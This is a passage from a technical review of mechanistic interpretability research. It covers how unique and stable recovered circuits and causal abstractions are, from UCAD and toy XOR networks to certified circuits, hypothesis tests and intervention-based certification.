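F and G are linear functions or small neural networks. Training maximises the log-probability of the recorded activations, leaving out any neuron the experimenter has fixed in that run. The graph must also have no loops and few links, and every factor must have its anchors.

In a layered network, a stricter rule replaces the ban on loops. All the neurons that feed a factor must come from earlier layers than all the neurons it feeds. UCAD measures violations with

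Σ (weight of links into the factor from layer p) × (weight of links out of it to layer c),

summed over every pair of layers in which p is the same as c or later. If a factor has incoming links from layer 2 with a total weight of 0.2 and outgoing links to layer 2 with a total weight of 3, the violation is 0.6. It reaches zero only when no information could flow sideways or backwards. This avoids the arrows between features of the same layer that undermined Causal Concept Graphs, the study of GPT-2 Medium described earlier.

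### Results on artificial data

Saulus and colleagues first tested UCAD on data from artificial factor graphs with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. They matched each learned factor with a true one and averaged the correlations. In the 13 settings where a perfect score is theoretically possible, the average was 0.83.

The 0.83 is closer to chance than it looks, because factors that are badly mixed together still correlate with the true ones. To get a baseline, Saulus and colleagues randomly rotated either the true or the learned factors before matching them in six of the settings. The scores were then 0.58 to 0.70, compared with 0.73 to 0.93 without the rotation, so UCAD did find individual factors.

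When the functions into and out of the factors were all nonlinear, the correlation fell to 0.64 with 16 variables and 0.62 with 64. Ordinary correlation can miss a factor that UCAD has recovered in a distorted form, such as the cube of the true value. The randomised dependence coefficient (RDC), which also detects nonlinear relationships, was 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64.

In one linear setting, training on recorded data alone worked about as well as training with interventions added (0.83 without interventions, 0.81 with them). But every artificial graph had anchors, and UCAD was given the right number of factors. Saulus and colleagues leave open what happens when that number is wrong.

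### Divisibility by 6

They then applied UCAD to five small networks trained to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each network receives six digits, has three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and is almost always right. A person would check whether the number is divisible by 2, using its last digit, and by 3, using the sum of its digits.

For each network, Saulus and colleagues recorded the 96 hidden neurons on 200,000 ordinary runs and on 48,000 runs in which they replaced one neuron's activation with a random value from its usual range. They compared the three factors UCAD learned with the concepts a person would use and with three irrelevant concepts. The table shows the score of the best-matching factor for each concept, averaged over the five networks.

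| Concept | Correlation | RDC |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The paper's main result is an RDC of 0.72 for the relevant concepts and 0.07 for the controls. The separate scores are safer to rely on, because the 0.72 is hard to reconcile with them. Matching three factors to three different concepts can't give an average above 0.63, even if one adds up all four relevant scores and divides by three.

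They show that one factor tracks whether the number is even. The evidence for the other concepts is weaker because the concepts overlap. Every multiple of 6 is even, so divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 6 have a correlation of 0.45. A factor that contained information only about evenness, and had a correlation of 0.80 with it, would therefore have a correlation of 0.36 with divisibility by 6, close to the measured 0.37.

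The RDC of 0.55 for divisibility by 6 is higher than the roughly 0.39 that evenness alone would explain. But divisibility by 6 is also the network's final answer, so a factor near the output could encode it whatever algorithm the network uses. Because divisibility by 3 and divisibility by 6 have a correlation of 0.63, such a factor would also score about 0.35 on divisibility by 3, close to the measured 0.32. These results therefore don't clearly show a separate variable for divisibility by 3, which the proposed algorithm needs. The controls, divisibility by 5, 7 and 11, can't reveal this problem because they are almost unrelated to divisibility by 6.

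Saulus and colleagues suggest that the networks may use another method, perhaps a shortcut that works only below one million. That is possible, but it means a low score can't count against UCAD, and the experiment can't show whether UCAD found the right graph.

The scores in the table come from ordinary runs, so they show only association. An interchange intervention would be a better test. The number 15 is divisible by 3 but odd, so the network should answer no. If one factor carries evenness, giving it the value it has for 4 should change the answer to yes. Saulus and colleagues haven't tried to steer a network through its factors and list this as future work.

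### Whether a deterministic network meets the assumptions

The theory assumes faithfulness and no hidden confounders to guarantee that UCAD can learn A from data. The proof that the factors form an abstraction needs neither assumption. The rule for reading Q and R from A is purely algebraic, so it holds wherever A comes from.

The divisibility networks violate the assumption that there are no hidden confounders, because the six input digits affect all the neurons in the first hidden layer but aren't among the 96 variables. This probably causes few errors, since arrows within a layer are forbidden and the digits reach later layers only through the first. In a transformer, the residual stream would let the input bypass the recorded components, so hidden confounding could create false arrows between layers.

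Adding the digits to the data would remove the confounder but further violate the faithfulness assumption, which already fails because the first hidden layer completely determines the second.

The interventions help because they add randomness that ordinary runs lack. Saulus and colleagues intervened on all 96 neurons, but their theorems don't establish that this makes up for the missing assumption.

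A deeper difficulty is that the true A is already known for these networks. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, unless training has set some weights to zero or left some neurons permanently inactive. The matrix A then splits into two factors, one between each pair of neighbouring layers, and every neuron is an anchor. By the uniqueness theorem, this is the only split with anchors, but it is useless as an explanation because each factor would have to carry the contents of a whole layer.

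UCAD's factors are single numbers, so three of them can only approximate what passes between the layers. The algorithm treats everything they miss as random noise, separate for each neuron. But in a deterministic network, the missing part is information, and several neurons may share it. A missing fourth factor would then act as a hidden confounder of the neurons it feeds. The theorems apply to data from a true factor graph, and only experiments on a trained network can show whether it is close enough to one.

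## How unique and how stable the recovered graphs are

A graph is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions fix it uniquely, or up to a stated set of alternatives. Recorded data often narrow the choice only to a Markov equivalence class of several graphs. Interventions rule out more graphs, but many circuits and high-level models can still remain. Most methods for finding these don't guarantee a unique result. Several graphs may pass the same test, and a new sample of prompts may produce a different one. The uniqueness theorem behind UCAD does guarantee a single factor graph for a given table of connections, provided every factor has anchors.

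### Two circuits for one Boolean function

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network small enough to check by hand. It takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines six nodes with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

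Equal nodes cancel out, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit that keeps only v₁ and sets the other nodes to zero also outputs x₂. So does a circuit that keeps only v₂ and v₄, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. The two circuits share no nodes, and each fails if it loses any node. Removing either circuit from the full network makes the output 0 on every input, so each also appears necessary.

Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 reproduce the output. Five of these contain no unnecessary nodes: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅.

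Choosing the smallest circuit would select v₁ alone, which wrongly implies that v₂ doesn't matter. In the full network, setting v₂ to 0 changes the output whenever x₁ is 1. The circuit with v₂ and v₄ wrongly implies that v₁ doesn't matter. Only the circuit containing v₁ to v₅ correctly predicts which single ablations can change the output. Requiring this as well makes the answer unique here, but the resulting circuit includes almost the whole network.

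Even "smallest" has several meanings. The circuit with v₁, v₂ and v₃ fails if it loses any one node but still works without both v₂ and v₃, so a search that removes one node at a time could stop too early. Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality and, for vision networks, use verification software to prove that a circuit matches its network across a continuous range of inputs. Such a proof rules out failures on untested inputs within the range, but it doesn't rule out a second circuit that also passes.

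### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) made a similar count for trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They used two methods to search one of these networks, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the XOR of two bits.

One search began with circuits. It ran every possible circuit as a standalone network, kept those that always gave the right answer, and looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate. The other search began with algorithms for XOR, such as "a or b, but not both". For each one, it looked for groups of neurons that perfectly matched the algorithm's intermediate steps under interchange interventions.

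| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Ways to label each circuit's neurons, on average | 535.8 |
| Perfect matches between neurons and two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect matches, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

A made-up network shows how one circuit can have two readings. It has inputs a and b and two hidden neurons.

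| Inputs | h₁ = a + b | h₂ = max(0, 2(a + b) − 1) | Output, 3h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Either neuron could represent OR if we count any positive value as "yes", or AND if we count only its highest value. If we label one neuron OR and the other AND, the output is "OR but not AND" either way, but an interchange intervention can distinguish the two labelings. If we copy h₂ = 3 from a run where both inputs are 1 into a run where both are 0, the output becomes −6, which counts as 0 with a cutoff of one half. This matches the reading of h₂ as AND, since the output should be 1 if h₂ represents OR.

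The labels behind the 535.8 figure only had to fit ordinary runs, so some might fail a test like this one. The 159 matches are stronger evidence because they held up under the interventions. The 85 circuits may also include some that differ only by a harmless extra connection, just as 11 of the 16 circuits in the previous example had superfluous nodes. However, the search for labels missed any gate that the network spreads over several neurons.

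As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when they began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off at about four gates. Large language models learn far more tasks but also have far more neurons, so these trends don't predict how many explanations they would have.

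Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about large networks.

### How circuits change with the data and settings

A circuit can also vary because researchers estimate it from a limited sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of patching an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. Estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) often varied by more than their average.

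They then repeated the circuit search on changed data, using three language models and up to three tasks. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, and recorded how often a circuit's answer differed from the full network's.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Answers that differ from the network's |
|---|---|---|
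| Resample the same prompts, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generate a new dataset | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits have 100 edges each, an index of 0.561 means they share 72. Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did. One likely reason is that a resample with repeats contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so it works like a smaller dataset. The paraphrasing row leaves out one of the three tasks, so it isn't fully comparable with the other rows.

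Changing the search settings could alter a circuit almost completely. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, although each disagreed with the network on about a fifth of prompts. On indirect object identification (IOI), circuits of 9 and 6 edges shared only one. But these circuits disagreed with the network on 69% of prompts, and there is little reason to expect two poor approximations to agree. The IOI result therefore shows that the search is sensitive to its settings, not that the model has many good circuits.

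Méloux and colleagues similarly distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates could reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of 100 edges each have an index of 0.8 when they share about 89 edges.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use resampling to guarantee stability. They run a circuit search on many random subsets of the prompts and keep a component only if nearly every run selects it. They exclude components that nearly every run rejects, and leave the rest undecided. If each run deletes a prompt with probability p, and a decision needs more than a share τ of the votes, then with high confidence it will survive any

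r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, rounded down. Deleting 90% of the prompts and requiring 95% of the votes gives r = 5.

The certified circuits in GPT-2 Small had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy. In vision networks, they were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image. This supports also judging circuits by their performance on new inputs, which can rule out those that fit quirks of one dataset. For a large model, the certificate could show that a circuit doesn't depend on a handful of prompts. But it covers only one search method with fixed settings, and a method that always returned the same wrong circuit would also pass.

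### When different circuits may be one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different edges compute different things. They gave a copying task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence such as A B C D, some other words and then A B C again, the model should predict D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. For each model and each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC three times with new words, which produced 75 circuits.

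The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. If each circuit had 100 edges, these averages would correspond to about 56 and 54 shared edges. The difference between the two averages is statistically reliable but much smaller than the variation between repeated searches.

The differences had little effect on performance. A circuit was 99–102% as accurate on another sample from its own band as on its original sample. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters, but the edges common to all five recovered only 14% of it in the largest model.

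Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that the edges specific to one band helped on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. But in every model, the improvement from adding these edges equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit. This suggests the test added all the remaining edges, including those found in several bands. If so, the result shows that whole circuits transfer well, but it is weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

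Two circuits can both transfer well and still be different mechanisms. The two Boolean circuits above, for example, use different nodes but would both transfer perfectly to every input. The edges shared by most conditions are better evidence of a single mechanism, because those edges alone account for nearly all of the circuits' performance.

In another test, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a run with words from one band into a run with words from another. In the four larger models, the output matched the run it was copied from at least 94% of the time. But in two of those four, the swap worked best at the last layer. By then the stream contains nearly everything needed for the answer, so the swap would succeed however the model had computed it.

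The most convincing check used small transformers trained to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In these models, the average Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they are this separate.

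For a large model, this approach could show that a set of circuits is interchangeable on the tested prompts. Researchers would need to repeat the search, keep the edges that recur, and test every circuit on the other circuits' prompts. They should also measure accuracy with only the chosen edges kept. Keeping every output of each chosen component raised the accuracy of the common edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, which could make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

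### Comparing algorithms without naming them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. The method makes variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then checks whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model, allowing for a linear transformation between them. If the two models use the same algorithm, each should be the closer match equally often. The score is 1 when this happens and 0 when a model's own variant is always closer.

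The researchers first tried this on networks with known algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43. The other two looked for duplicates by counting, and their average score against the sorting networks was only 0.01.

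On IOI, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But models in the same family also have similar training data and architecture, which could by themselves make the models' activations alike. If the method proves reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. They would still need a circuit for each model to make the variants, so uncertainty about the circuits would make the comparison uncertain too.

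### Hypothesis tests and known answers

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns three common requirements for a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full network should each outperform the other on about half the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full network's performance.
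- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should do more damage than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The study applied them to two circuits with known graphs from compiled Tracr models and four circuits that researchers had found by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
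| Completing a Python function's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

About half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without making the circuits less faithful. Both circuits also leave out useful parts. They are still far from arbitrary, since both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network.

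A failed test is more informative than a pass, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data show no clear problem. A poor circuit could therefore pass if there are too few prompts, and the study didn't measure how often that happens. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the full network does better on each prompt, not by how much. For a large model, these tests could show that a proposed circuit is incomplete or too big. They couldn't show that it is the only one, because both Boolean circuits reproduce the network, leave out nothing useful and have no unneeded nodes. MIB, the circuit benchmark, has the same limit when it ranks circuits by faithfulness, since two different circuits can score equally well.

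Researchers can directly check whether a method finds the right graph only if they already know the network's graph. Compiled networks meet this condition, but they can be tidier than trained ones. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction in most of the Tracr models they examined. A method that fails on such a network is clearly faulty, but it may also fail on a large model with backups and overlapping features even if it succeeds here.

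### Interventions that separate the candidates

Whether it matters that several explanations fit depends on how they will be used. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Removing either circuit is enough to disable the Boolean network, but predicting what happens if v₃ fails requires a more complete explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, because it didn't single one out in their experiments on small networks, and one extra node is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm.

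Another option is to find an experiment for which the remaining explanations predict different results, as with the value of h₂ above. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, automate this search:

1. Start with every candidate model that fits the recorded data.
2. Find the cheapest allowed intervention on which two candidates disagree.
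3. Run it on the network and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no allowed intervention separates the remaining candidates.

If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate now matches the network on all the allowed interventions, including those nobody ran. Several candidates may remain, but their differences don't affect the results of these interventions.

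Khanzadeh and colleagues tried the method on 18 networks that take three handwritten digits as input. The first digit determines whether the network should read the left or the right one, and the network outputs whether that digit is at least 5. In the recorded images, digits of 5 or more were reddish and lower ones greenish, so colour and shape predicted the answer equally well. Networks that had learned to use colour were right on every ordinary image, but a causal model based on shape mispredicted the results of 32% of the interventions that recoloured a digit or swapped it for another.

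The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what a network used. Six of the networks had a known mixture of shape and colour built in. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates.

The method failed when all the candidates shared the same mistake. Three networks had a bypass around a unit that all the candidates relied on. Because the candidates agreed about that unit, the method had no basis for testing it. When the method could intervene on the unit and change the image in a wide range of ways, 97% of the runs ended with a false certificate. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates.

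Nobody has a complete list of candidate explanations for a large language model. These networks also had one unit for each digit, whereas a language model may spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers would first have to find the directions that represent the variable, and that search can also have several answers. Random interventions don't require a list of candidates, so researchers can already use them to look for errors in a proposed circuit.
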